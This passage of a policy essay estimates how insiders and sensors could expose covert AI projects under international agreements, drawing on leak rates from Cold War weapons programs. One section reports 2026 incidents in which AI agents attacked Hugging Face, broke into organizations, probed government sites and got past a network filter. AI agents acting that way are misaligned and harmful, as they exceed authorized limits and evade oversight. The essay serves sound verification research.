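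Military scientists still gossiped, telling Biopreparat colleagues things they had no right to know. Pasechnik never read the memorandum in which the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly urged the party leadership to build a modern germ program, but friends in the Academy of Sciences told him what was in it. The number of people with clearance therefore understates how many could have alerted a foreign government, though much of what people without clearance could have offered was hearsay, which governments had trouble believing.

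Freedom to travel mattered. Pasechnik defected during a visit to France, and Alibek left after the Soviet Union had collapsed. By 1999 some 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated, according to Issues in Science and Technology. But the predicted mass exodus did not happen. Most people stayed even when their institutes stopped paying them, partly because few Russians wanted to leave family and friends.

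Evidence about the treatment of families is thinner. The Iraqi engineer who described the calutrons had gone home from abroad only to get his family out. A state that keeps relatives at home can make a scientist on a foreign trip hesitate to defect without any open threat. The early Soviet germ program controlled its scientists directly. Zilinskas describes a 1933 secret police laboratory in a former monastery, where the staff lived in the monks' cells and needed special permission to leave the grounds. Stalin's police later arrested microbiologists and put some of them to work as prisoners.

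Some of those who talked, including Gerhardt and Mirzayanov, did so because they believed the work was wrong, but the Tinners had worked for money before they informed. The KGB's briefings about an American germ program gave Soviet scientists a reason to accept the work, though some found the briefings slanted. The scientists also had career reasons to accept it. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would refuse money for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation, but his interviews with former weapons scientists led him to think that Ovchinnikov had used the germ program to get money and influence.

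The cases don't show the relative importance of these causes. The same governments restricted travel, divided knowledge and punished disloyalty, so no two programs differ in only one respect.

### Grimes's model of leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a formula for the effect of numbers and time. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that large hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, could not have stayed secret. He let *p* be the chance that one participant reveals the secret in a year, deliberately or by accident. If *N* people take part, the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Treating that as a constant yearly rate gives the chance of exposure within *t* years:

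*L* = 1 − exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk, that people act independently and that any leak ends the secret. It leaves out discovery by outsiders. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper on the same model, calls it "memoryless", meaning that someone who has kept quiet for ten years is as likely to talk next year as a new recruit.

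Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals in American agencies: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance program PRISM, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least a 50 percent chance of being exposed by the time it came out. For PRISM, counting 30,000 agency staff over six years, this gives 4.09 leaks per million people per year. Tuskegee gives almost the same figure, and the FBI case, with 500 people, gives about 60 times more. Using the PRISM figure, he calculated that a secret has less than a 5 percent chance of leaking over five years only if about 2,500 people or fewer share it. Over ten years, the limit is about 1,260.

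Readers soon criticized the mathematics. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the economist Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had published methods in 1972 for handling changing probabilities. When participants died or left, Grimes's original formula made the chance that the secret had already come out fall over time, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced it with a formula that adds up the risk from each year. The results for a constant number of people did not change.

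Those results are also flawed because the yearly rate in the formula is itself a probability and can never exceed one. Even a conspiracy with millions of participants would therefore need three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. Grimes gives the moon-landing hoax, with 411,000 participants, 3.7 years. Using the expected number of leaks per year, *N* times *p*, as the rate would give 1.8 years. For 30,000 people the two methods differ by only about 6 percent, so the flaw hardly matters for the weapons programs.

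Hagen objects that three exposed secrets are a small and biased sample, since a secret that never came out cannot be in it. Grimes concedes that this may make *p* too high, but argues that he offset the bias by deliberately overstating how many people knew. For PRISM, for example, he counted the whole agency, when only some of its staff could have known. Ross (2022) complains in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that Grimes also treats every employee of an organization as a conspirator when he applies the figure to the supposed hoaxes. Ross adds that the argument cannot rule out a small group that never needs new members.

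Hagen also denies that one leak is enough. A technician at the telephone company AT&T described its cooperation with the National Security Agency in 2006, and two of the agency's employees raised alarms before Edward Snowden did, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. The same applies to weapons programs. In 2002 the CIA did not pass on reports from relatives who said that Iraq's weapons work had ended. Grimes's *p* combines the chance that someone talks with the separate chance that officials act on it.

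### Testing the model on Biopreparat

Biopreparat is a useful test because its staff numbers are roughly known and Pasechnik was its first major defector. One defection among 30,000 employees over 15 years is a rate of 2.2 per million people per year. The same calculation for PRISM gives 5.6, which differs from Grimes's published figure because Grimes assumes a one-half chance of exposure instead of one full leak. The PRISM rate is about 2.5 times higher than Biopreparat's, a small difference when each rate rests on a single event.

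Both the duration and the number of people need correcting. Pasechnik defected 18 years after the decision of 1971. Alibek (1999), in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees, but Issues in Science and Technology attributes to him a figure of 40,000, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. FAS gives 25,000 to 32,000 for the entire Soviet program, far below the other estimates. These disagreements matter less than whether the count includes all employees or only those who knew the program's purpose. A University of Maryland presentation reports that 30 of the 4,200 people at the Vector institute had officially been told the purpose. At that proportion, about 230 of Biopreparat's 32,000 employees would have known.

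| People counted, over 18 years | Person-years | Leaks per million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Soviet program, 65,000 | 1,170,000 | 0.9 |
| Biopreparat, 40,000 | 720,000 | 1.4 |
| Biopreparat, 32,000 | 576,000 | 1.7 |
| Biopreparat's scientists and engineers, 9,000 | 162,000 | 6.2 |
| Those officially told the purpose, about 230 | 4,100 | 240 |

These rates assume full staffing from the start. If Biopreparat grew steadily from nothing to 32,000 people, the number of person-years halves and the rate doubles to 3.5. Other employees may also have talked, as the State Department's 1992 file suggests. Five leaks in total would raise the rate for 32,000 people from 1.7 to 8.7. Even if Pasechnik's was the only leak, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.6 to 8.

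Iraq gives a similar result. Its nuclear program employed about 27,000 people, and nine years passed between the start of the calutron work and the engineer's escape in 1991. That is one defector in 243,000 person-years, or 4.1 per million person-years. But he left only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

For South Africa, with at most 250 people over 15 years, the rate of 1.7 per million implies less than a 1 percent chance that anyone would talk, while the rate of 240 implies about 60 percent. South Africa's bomb builders knew what they were making, so they resemble the few cleared people at Vector more than the thousands who were told a cover story. Their silence was therefore only mildly surprising, and could reflect either loyalty or luck.

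## What staff and sensors could see of a secret AI project

Nobody knows whether a secret AI project could run with as few people as South Africa's bomb program, but it would have no test shafts, reactor or shipments of centrifuge parts for outsiders to find. Aaron Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI research "appears more difficult to detect" than past weapons programs. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work toward AI far more capable than people.

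Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit AI development. Most of the proposals focus on training, in which thousands of specialized chips may run for months to fit a model to huge amounts of data. Some would also restrict research into better methods. No such agreement is in force, so nobody has yet tried to catch a state breaking one.

### What carries over from the weapons cases

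Biological weapons programs are the closest comparison to a secret AI project, because both use equipment that also has permitted uses. A data center can run existing models for customers or train a forbidden one, and a photograph of the building does not show which it is doing.

A secret AI project would also depend on foreign suppliers, as Libya's nuclear program did. The Tinners knew what Libya was buying because they helped to make it. Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories can produce them, so their employees could notice unusual orders. Inspectors could also compare the number of chips the factories have made with the number inspectors have located, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's growth medium.

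A count of chips would have gaps, however. CNAS, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling into China had probably been large enough to undermine American export controls significantly. Missing chips might be in a secret project or with an ordinary firm that wanted faster computers, so a gap could mislead officials, as the gaps in Iraq's accounts of its germ weapons program did.

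Inspectors found uranium particles at Iranian sites more than 15 years after the work there, but an AI training run leaves no comparable trace in dust or soil. The evidence consists of code, logs and people's memories. That makes staff more important, but it also makes computer intrusion more useful, because an AI project keeps almost all of its work on computers. By most accounts, computer intrusion supplied the decisive pictures of Syria's reactor. A government running a secret AI project would presumably guard its computers better than Syria's officials did.

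| Question | Evidence from outside | Evidence from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Does a large data center exist? | Buildings, power use, chip makers' sales records | The people who build and run it |
| How many chips does a country have? | Factory output and customer records, less reliable where smuggling is common | Employees of dealers, buyers and cloud companies |
| Is a data center training a new model? | Little, unless inspectors have installed monitoring devices | Logs, and the staff who run the jobs |
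| Does the training use a forbidden method? | Almost none | Code, and the researchers who wrote it |
| What is the research for? | Almost none | Research plans, and the people who set the aims |

### Experiments that need few chips

Scher's argument about detection rests partly on a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which examined the technical innovations used in two models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, a high-end chip made by Nvidia. Eight H100s are more than most consumers own, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

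The other half of the innovations needed more. Ideas that work in a small experiment often fail in a large model, and Scher cites a study that found several of the most important innovations gave different benefits at different scales. Someone who wanted to overtake the leading developers would therefore have to test ideas on many more chips, which would be easier to detect. How much a shortage of chips slows research is not publicly known. Barnett's figure covers only two models whose developers had published their methods, so it is weak evidence of what other companies have done in private.

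If AI follows the pattern of the Soviet germ program, sensors would be most useful for detecting large training runs, as satellites were for detecting production plants, and insiders would matter most for revealing the research that comes before those runs.

Whether that early research matters depends on what an agreement forbids. MIRI's 2025 draft agreement, which Scher summarizes, would control both chips and research, on the reasoning that better methods and data would let AI keep improving even if computing power stood still. Governments would locate and monitor a large share of the world's AI chips, aiming to find every group of chips that is not trivially small. Companies could keep running existing models but could not train much larger ones. Some research would be legal but monitored. Each member would have to "prohibit and prevent" other, banned research, though the draft leaves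 most enforcement details to national governments.

A handful of researchers with a few machines could violate such a ban. Inspectors would have to find people rather than buildings, which was never the main task in the nuclear cases.

### A declared company and a secret state project

An AI company known to the inspectors might break one of the draft's rules in part of its business, or a government might run a project the inspectors do not know exists. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance or make violations harder, sorted by target and then by an informal ranking of costs and benefits.

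| Target | Number of methods | Ranked highest | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Declared organizations | 12 | AI-assisted review of code | Resident auditors, monitoring of work computers |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Checking what users ask models to do |
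| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of models that can do AI research | Keeping such models and methods secure |

At a declared company, inspectors can request records and station people on site. Regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes something similar for AI companies. Automated tools could scan all of a company's code and report only the suspicious parts, which would protect its trade secrets. Several employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that no banned research was under way. Scher thinks this would be cheap but useless against a highly competent violator.

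Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect a covert project. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. He models the rewards on an American program that gives people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the money regulators collect, and that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That program suits companies better than states because it depends on a government that can fine the offender and protect the informant, and in a covert state project the government is the offender.

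Asylum for families addresses the problem that a state can keep an informant's relatives at home. Scher also wants leaders to announce that taking part in a secret project is a serious offense, even if a superior orders it, and researchers to be taught the rules and how to report violations. Teaching researchers could matter as much as the rewards, given how little Soviet scientists said they knew of the germ weapons treaty. But a government planning to cheat would have little reason to make the announcement or teach the rules honestly.

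There would also have to be a way for tips to lead to searches. Scher suggests warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse, but no member has ever done so.

All eleven weapons programs in the count belonged to states, so they are a reasonable guide to how often someone would expose a secret state project but a poor guide to how often employees would report their company. Company staff may be able to resign, travel and hire lawyers, and an inspector might work in the same building. It would also be easier to punish staff for staying silent if the law required them to report.

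### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also relies on personnel, who provide half of its six proposed "layers" of verification. The proposal draws on interviews with 18 experts and covers only large projects (those using thousands of chips for months). Mauricio Baker, the lead author, also wrote the study of nuclear verification that counted the ways the IAEA learned of undeclared sites.

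Three of the six layers use hardware: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Inspectors could compare the results with what a company said its chips were doing. The other three layers rely on people.

| Layer | What it would do | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | Let staff report violations privately, within a narrow scope | Simple, with precedents, and ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
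| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted signals and computer intrusion | A state may be able to do it alone | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of all three is unclear. They still regard the six layers as largely independent and think a complete version of any one could verify compliance by itself. The hardware layers still need substantial research before they would be hard to evade, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely mostly on people. The proposal includes satellite images and public information only as less robust supplements.

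The personnel layers are probably not independent. If the few people who know about a project stay loyal, nobody reports it, nobody tells the truth in an interview and no foreign service recruits a spy. Intelligence services could still intercept messages or break into computers, but whistleblowing and interviews would fail together. The sources in the weapons cases also depended on one another.

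Interviews work best when inspectors already have evidence from another source, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's growth medium. Better lie detection might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that it could be abused. Scher notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening staff, though he thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, cites an AI system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory and expects it to do worse elsewhere. Even with a false-positive rate of only 2 percent, screening 1,000 honest researchers would produce about 20 false suspects.

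Both proposals include warnings about misuse. A government could use monitoring of researchers for political repression, and inspectors could leak secrets or suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower programs are among the least intrusive options on Scher's list, which is a reason to set them up even if it is uncertain how much they would reveal.

### Hidden chips in *AI 2040*

A different plan would make secret research less important by focusing on chips. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to let each other see their AI research, move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can audit, and raise the permitted level of AI together.

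Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two countries would find the chips. Most are in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant can supply, so they are hard to hide. Chip makers' sales records would help trace the rest. The forecasters estimate that governments could account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast interview about the plan, say that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare.

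The plan assumes that a country hides the remaining 1.5 percent and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. Alexander reports that the forecasters calculated such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because computing power drives progress and the hidden project would have far less of it than the open ones. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or one in 400 of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

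The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that if China competently diverted chips, starting a year before the agreement, it could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate accounts for the chance of being caught while acquiring the chips, but not for later discovery. The forecasters said that their team members had different intuitions about it and that more work could improve it considerably.

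The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 percent chance that a covert project in this scenario would both stay undetected and advance fast enough, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader objected that a country might also want an agreement simply to slow its rival, and could run a secret project as a bonus. Such a government might cheat even if it were unlikely to overtake anyone.

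If confirming a secret AI project took nine years, the median for the weapons programs, other governments would have little of the ten-year margin left to respond. An informant who spoke in the second year would give them much more time.

The estimate also depends on research progress. With 500,000 chips, a hidden project could run more than 60,000 eight-chip experiments at once, but it would lack the computing power to train the largest models. The discovery of a much more efficient method would reduce that disadvantage. Critics of the plan think such a discovery is likely and want to restrict the sharing of research. The plan would keep research open to everyone, and it acknowledges that a new method would therefore reach covert projects immediately. It would steer companies toward gains from larger training runs, which are harder for a small secret project to copy.

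Staff would therefore have different things to report under the two designs. Under MIRI's draft, an informant might need to report a small team doing banned experiments. Under *AI 2040*, the most valuable informant would know the location of an undeclared data center. Such a site would also need builders, suppliers and technicians.

### Automation and the number of witnesses

AI may reduce the number of people who could inform on either kind of project, and opinions differ on whether that makes human sources more or less important.

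Thomas Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher who served in the CIA until 2014, argues in the agency's journal that AI will make human spies more important. He expects AI to make satellite analysis and other technical collection so cheap that many countries will have it and none will gain much advantage from it, while well-placed spies will still be rare. He also expects AI to fill electronic channels with convincing fakes. For example, a government could hide each important telephone call among ten invented ones. Intercepts alone would then be worthless, but an agent who knew which calls were real could make them useful again. Finally, he argues that if AI makes electronic communication insecure, people may need other ways to communicate.

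His article also gives reasons to expect more trouble with informants. AI makes it easier for a fabricator to invent a consistent story and support it with false documents and photographs, which used to require an intelligence agency's help. Inspectors would have to check every picture against independent evidence, as American analysts did with the photographs of Syria's reactor. Security services can also use AI to watch foreign intelligence officers and anyone they meet, which would make recruiting a source more dangerous. However, Mulligan observes that many people in AI are uneasy about their own work, and that some care more about its dangers than about which country wins.

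Mulligan acknowledges that human sources are useful only while people have access to the information, and that the whole effort becomes less valuable as fewer people do. This is the main limit on his argument. He was writing about the value of an additional spy, which can rise even as the number of possible spies falls, but the designers of an agreement have to worry about that number.

The companies' own figures suggest that it is starting to fall. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, based on ratings by its own models. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*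 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

People are still involved in this work. Humans supervised Claude in its leading role, and OpenAI says people set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Outside evidence casts more doubt on what agents can do alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

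So far, AI seems to have reduced the need for people to write code more than the need for people who know what a project is for. The people who choose a project's aims could still report them. But a project that needs fewer programmers can be more selective about whom it admits, and those who remain would probably be senior and trusted. Such a group would be more like South Africa's bomb builders than Biopreparat's thousands of employees.

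Scher thinks automation would help both violators and inspectors. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers. But inspectors could monitor AI systems intensively without the legal and moral objections that apply to monitoring people, and logs of the systems' work could be more complete than anyone's memory. The logs help only if inspectors know the chips exist, and Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. Today a violator needs human experts as well as computing power. Once AI can do most research, a violator would need only computing power, so an agreement signed before then would have more potential witnesses than one signed after.

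Scher thinks that the researchers who matter most for the most advanced AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. He also guesses that a ban would cut such research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. The people who carried on would be those least troubled by the ban, which is another reason to expect fewer reports from them than from AI staff in general.

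### How the incidents of 2026 became known

A few events in 2026 show how outsiders learn of something an AI company did not intend. In each case, AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, did something that nobody had authorized.

Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, gave the first alert when it announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack while taking a test of hacking skills, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

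In the other cases the company disclosed the incident first. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed U.S. government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press. The Press Trust of India described another OpenAI case, in which an agent got around an internet filter on September 20 and asked an outside chatbot questions.

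| Incident | When it happened | First known through |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Victim, July 16 |
| Break-ins at three organizations by Anthropic's models | From April | Company, July 30 |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Not established here | Company, September |
| Probing of U.S. government websites | Summer | Company, September |
| Questions to an outside chatbot | September 20 | Company, by September 25 |

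A victim revealed one of the five events in the table, and companies revealed the other four. No government, newspaper or employee is known to have revealed any of them first. Two or three of the entries could change, because someone at a company may have pressed managers to publish, and the government offices may have noticed the probing before OpenAI announced it. The Wall Street Journal did break a related story in September, when it reported that OpenAI was shelving a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. The table excludes that story because the tests were internal, but if the newspaper's source was an employee, it is the closest of these events to an insider's disclosure.

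The companies' announcements count as self-declarations because no outsider is known to have had evidence that forced the companies to make them. But Anthropic's first announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, when every developer had reason to check its own records and expect questions. The table omits any incidents that companies found and kept quiet, just as the count of eleven omits undiscovered weapons programs.

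None of these incidents broke an international agreement. They were mistakes that the companies wanted to stop, and the companies held the logs that explained them. A government that ordered a secret training run would hold similar logs but would not want to publish them. The run might also have no victim, because a government can train a forbidden model without breaking into anyone's computers.

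## A worked estimate for an AI agreement

Only staff, sensors or a foreign intelligence service would reveal a forbidden training run that had no victim. The weapons record gives a starting figure for detection through staff, but applying it to AI requires several guesses. The calculation below keeps the guesses separate so that readers can replace any they disagree with.

### A yearly rate for AI staff

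The eleven weapons programs stayed secret for a combined 65 years, and insiders gave the first alert once in that time, a rate of 1.5 percent per program per year. A rate per person depends on how many people knew what their program was for, and rough figures exist for only two programs, about 230 people in Biopreparat and at most 250 in South Africa. If 250 was typical, the programs add up to 65 × 250 = 16,250 person-years, and one alert in that time is about 62 per million person-years.

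Leak rates per employee provide a check on the estimate of 62 leaks per million person-years. Biopreparat's rate was 1.7 for its whole workforce and about 240 for the staff officially told its purpose. Adding South Africa's 3,750 person-years, with no known leak, to the 4,100 for those Biopreparat staff lowers the second rate to 127. The estimate is about half that, partly because Pasechnik confirmed an older suspicion and so does not count as a first alert. But the estimate assumes that 250 people knew the purpose of a typical program, which may be too low. Iraq's nuclear program had 7,000 scientists, and many of them must have guessed its purpose. If 1,000 people knew, the estimate falls to 15.

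The next guess is how many people in an AI project would recognize a violation. In a declared company with 3,000 staff, one research group would probably do the forbidden work, but others would schedule the chips, review the code and pay the bills. The calculation assumes that one employee in five, or 600 people, would know enough. In a secret state project with 500 staff, it assumes that everyone would, because few people could work at a hidden site without wondering why it was hidden.

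The last adjustment, for reporting channels and protection, has the least evidence behind it. For the company, the factor is 10, which is about 4 multiplied by 2.5. The 4 comes from the FBI's faulty forensic work, one of the scandals David Grimes used in his model of leaks. He estimated a rate of roughly 245 leaks per million people per year for that scandal, four times the weapons rate. The FBI staff lived in a democracy but had no special reporting channel. The 2.5 is a guess at what anonymous reporting, legal protection and rewards would add.

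Some evidence supports a large factor. Scher cites a 1973 order in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The replies filled nearly 700 pages. But Baker and colleagues cite press reports that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers.

For the state project, the factor is only 1.5. Foreign rewards and asylum might make staff more willing to talk, but the government would choose staff for loyalty, watch them and keep their families in the country.

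| Step | Declared company | Secret state project | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3,000 | 500 | Example |
| Share who would recognize a violation | 20% | 100% | Judgment |
| People who know | 600 | 500 | Arithmetic |
| Reports per million person-years | 62 | 62 | Weapons cases, if 250 people knew in each |
| Yearly rate without new protection | 3.7% | 3.1% | Arithmetic |
| Factor for channels and protection | 10 | 1.5 | Judgment |
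| Yearly rate | 37% | 4.6% | Arithmetic |
| Chance of a report within 1 year | 31% | 4.5% | 1 − exp(−rate × years) |
| Within 2 years | 52% | 9% | Same |
| Within 5 years | 84% | 21% | Same |

For the company over two years, the formula gives 1 − exp(−0.37 × 2), or 52 percent. The chance of a report reaches 50 percent after 1.9 years at the company and after 15 years in the state project. Almost the same number of staff know about the project in each case, so nearly all of the difference comes from the factor for protection.

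### Whether the report would come in time

A report helps only if other governments can confirm it and respond before the work is finished. In the weapons cases, the median confirmation came about four years after the median first alert. Confirmation should be much quicker at a company with inspectors on site. Scher notes that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search would often find written records. Three months is a reasonable guess for such a company. For a state project, the table uses both the historical four years and an optimistic one year.

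The forbidden work itself could take from months to more than a decade. A large training run takes a few months, so a company could finish a forbidden one within half a year. At the long end, *AI 2040* estimates that a hidden project would need a decade or more.

| Time the forbidden work takes | Company, 3 months to confirm | State, 1 year to confirm | State, 4 years to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
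| 6 months | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 24% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 48% | 4.5% | 0 |
| 5 years | 83% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 10 years | 97% | 34% | 24% |

Each entry is the chance that an insider reports early enough. Company staff would probably expose a long violation in time, but would usually be too late to expose a single training run. Staff in the state project would probably be too late in every row.

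The time available may also shrink. *Introducing Plan A* warns that, as chips and methods improve, AI systems that now need a data center the size of a city may one day need only the hardware of a university laboratory. A secret project would then move up the table toward the rows where a report cannot help. It might also need fewer people.

### What silence proves

Years without a report are strong evidence against a secret project only if insiders would probably have exposed one by now. Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has a secret project, and a 40 percent chance that insiders would have exposed such a project by now. In 100 such situations, 20 contain a project. Insiders expose 8 of these, which leaves 12 hidden projects among the 92 situations without a report. The chance of a project is now 12/92, or about 13 percent.

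If *p* is the starting chance and *d* is the chance that insiders would have spoken, the general formula is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

| Starting chance of a project | Insiders would have exposed it: 10% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 20% | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| 50% | 47% | 38% | 17% |

Silence from a weak source barely lowers the suspicion that a covert project exists. In the worked example, five years of silence lower a 20 percent suspicion to about 17 percent for the state project and about 4 percent for the company.

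The 17 percent estimate assumes officials know that the project, if it exists, is five years old. If it could have begun at any time in the past five years, the average chance that someone has already reported it is about 11 percent, not 21, and the absence of a report lowers the suspicion only to 18 percent. A lack of public news also doesn't show that no one has reported a project. Britain and the United States at first kept what Pasechnik had told them to themselves, so members of the public who were reassured by the lack of news in early 1990 would have been wrong.

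### Adding sensors

Technical detection depends on the size of the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power use of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, and cites a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would draw about 13 megawatts and would have been among those 500. A government could still keep the demand off the power grid by using reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which can generate up to a few hundred megawatts.

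*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors could not completely rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them, and expects that investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave about a million chips untraced, or 5 percent, more than three times the 1.5 percent that *AI 2040* assumes a cheating government could hide. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have at most a million chips, and only if one owner had all of them.

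No published source gives a yearly chance that sensors would find a secret AI project. Chip smuggling is a loose comparison. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, so about 45 percent had surfaced. With a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million for the total, the share could be anywhere from 19 percent to nearly all. Some of that evidence must have come from people in the trade, and a state hiding an AI project would be more careful than a chip smuggler.

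The 50 percent chance that sensors expose the project within five years is therefore a judgment, and a generous one for a small site. If insiders and sensors are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes the state project in that time is 1 − 0.79 × 0.50, or about 60 percent.

Detection by insiders and detection by sensors are unlikely to be independent, because a government that screens its staff well will probably also hide its buildings well. Suppose half of the governments that cheat are careful and half are careless. Within five years, insiders expose 5 percent of the careful projects and 37 percent of the careless ones, while sensors find 20 percent of the careful projects and 80 percent of the careless ones. The averages are still 21 percent for insiders and 50 percent for sensors, but the chance that at least one of them reveals a project falls to 56 percent.

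| Result | Independent sources | Careful and careless governments |
|---|---|---|
| State project exposed within 5 years | 60% | 56% |
| Exposed within 10 years | 84% | 70% |
| Chance of a project after 10 silent years, starting from 20% | 4% | 7% |
| Exposed by six methods that each find 50% | 98% | 87% |

The gap is small over five years and grows with time, because the projects found early mostly belong to careless governments. After five years, 86 percent of the projects still hidden belong to careful governments, the ones an agreement most needs to catch.

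Adding methods also widens the gap. The last row uses the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose, each with an invented success rate of 50 percent. If the layers were independent, together they would miss 1.6 percent of violations. If each layer instead found 20 percent of careful projects and 80 percent of careless ones, the six together would miss 13 percent, eight times as many.

A lead from one source can also help analysts confirm a program with another. In Syria, an early lead narrowed the search to one stretch of river, and a tip about a hidden data center would narrow a search in the same way. That would shorten confirmation, which for a state project could matter as much as a higher chance of a first report. Cutting confirmation from four years to one raises the chance of a timely report on a five-year project from 4.5 to 17 percent.

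### The cost of false reports

Every channel that attracts honest informants also attracts mistaken or malicious ones. The public record on weapons programs contains six true and three false reports from insiders, or only one and a half investigations for each true report. An AI agreement would require many more investigations for each true report, because it would receive reports about many countries and companies that had done nothing wrong.

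If a country has a 20 percent chance of having a secret project, and one plausible false report about it arrives every five years, the expected number of true reports over those five years is 0.20 × 0.21, or 0.042. Inspectors would receive about 24 false reports for each true one, and would carry out about 25 investigations to find it.

For the company, assume one false report a year for every 1,000 staff, from people who misunderstand the rules or have a grudge. That makes 15 false reports in five years, against 0.20 × 0.84 = 0.17 true ones, or about 90 investigations for each violation found. These would be far easier than investigations of a state, which might mean demanding a short-notice inspection. An inspector already in the building could settle many company reports by reading the logs.

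Checking reports before acting on them would help a great deal. If a desk check of names, dates and places rejected 90 percent of the false reports and wrongly dropped 10 percent of the true ones, inspectors would need about 4 full investigations for each true report about a state and about 11 for each true report about a company. Baker and colleagues note that officials could also presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in the nuclear regime.

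An agreement that deters cheating raises the number of investigations per true report. In the state example, if the chance of a secret project falls from 20 to 5 percent, that number rises from 25 to about 96 before any desk checks. Officials who judged the channel by the share of reports that proved true might close it while it was working.

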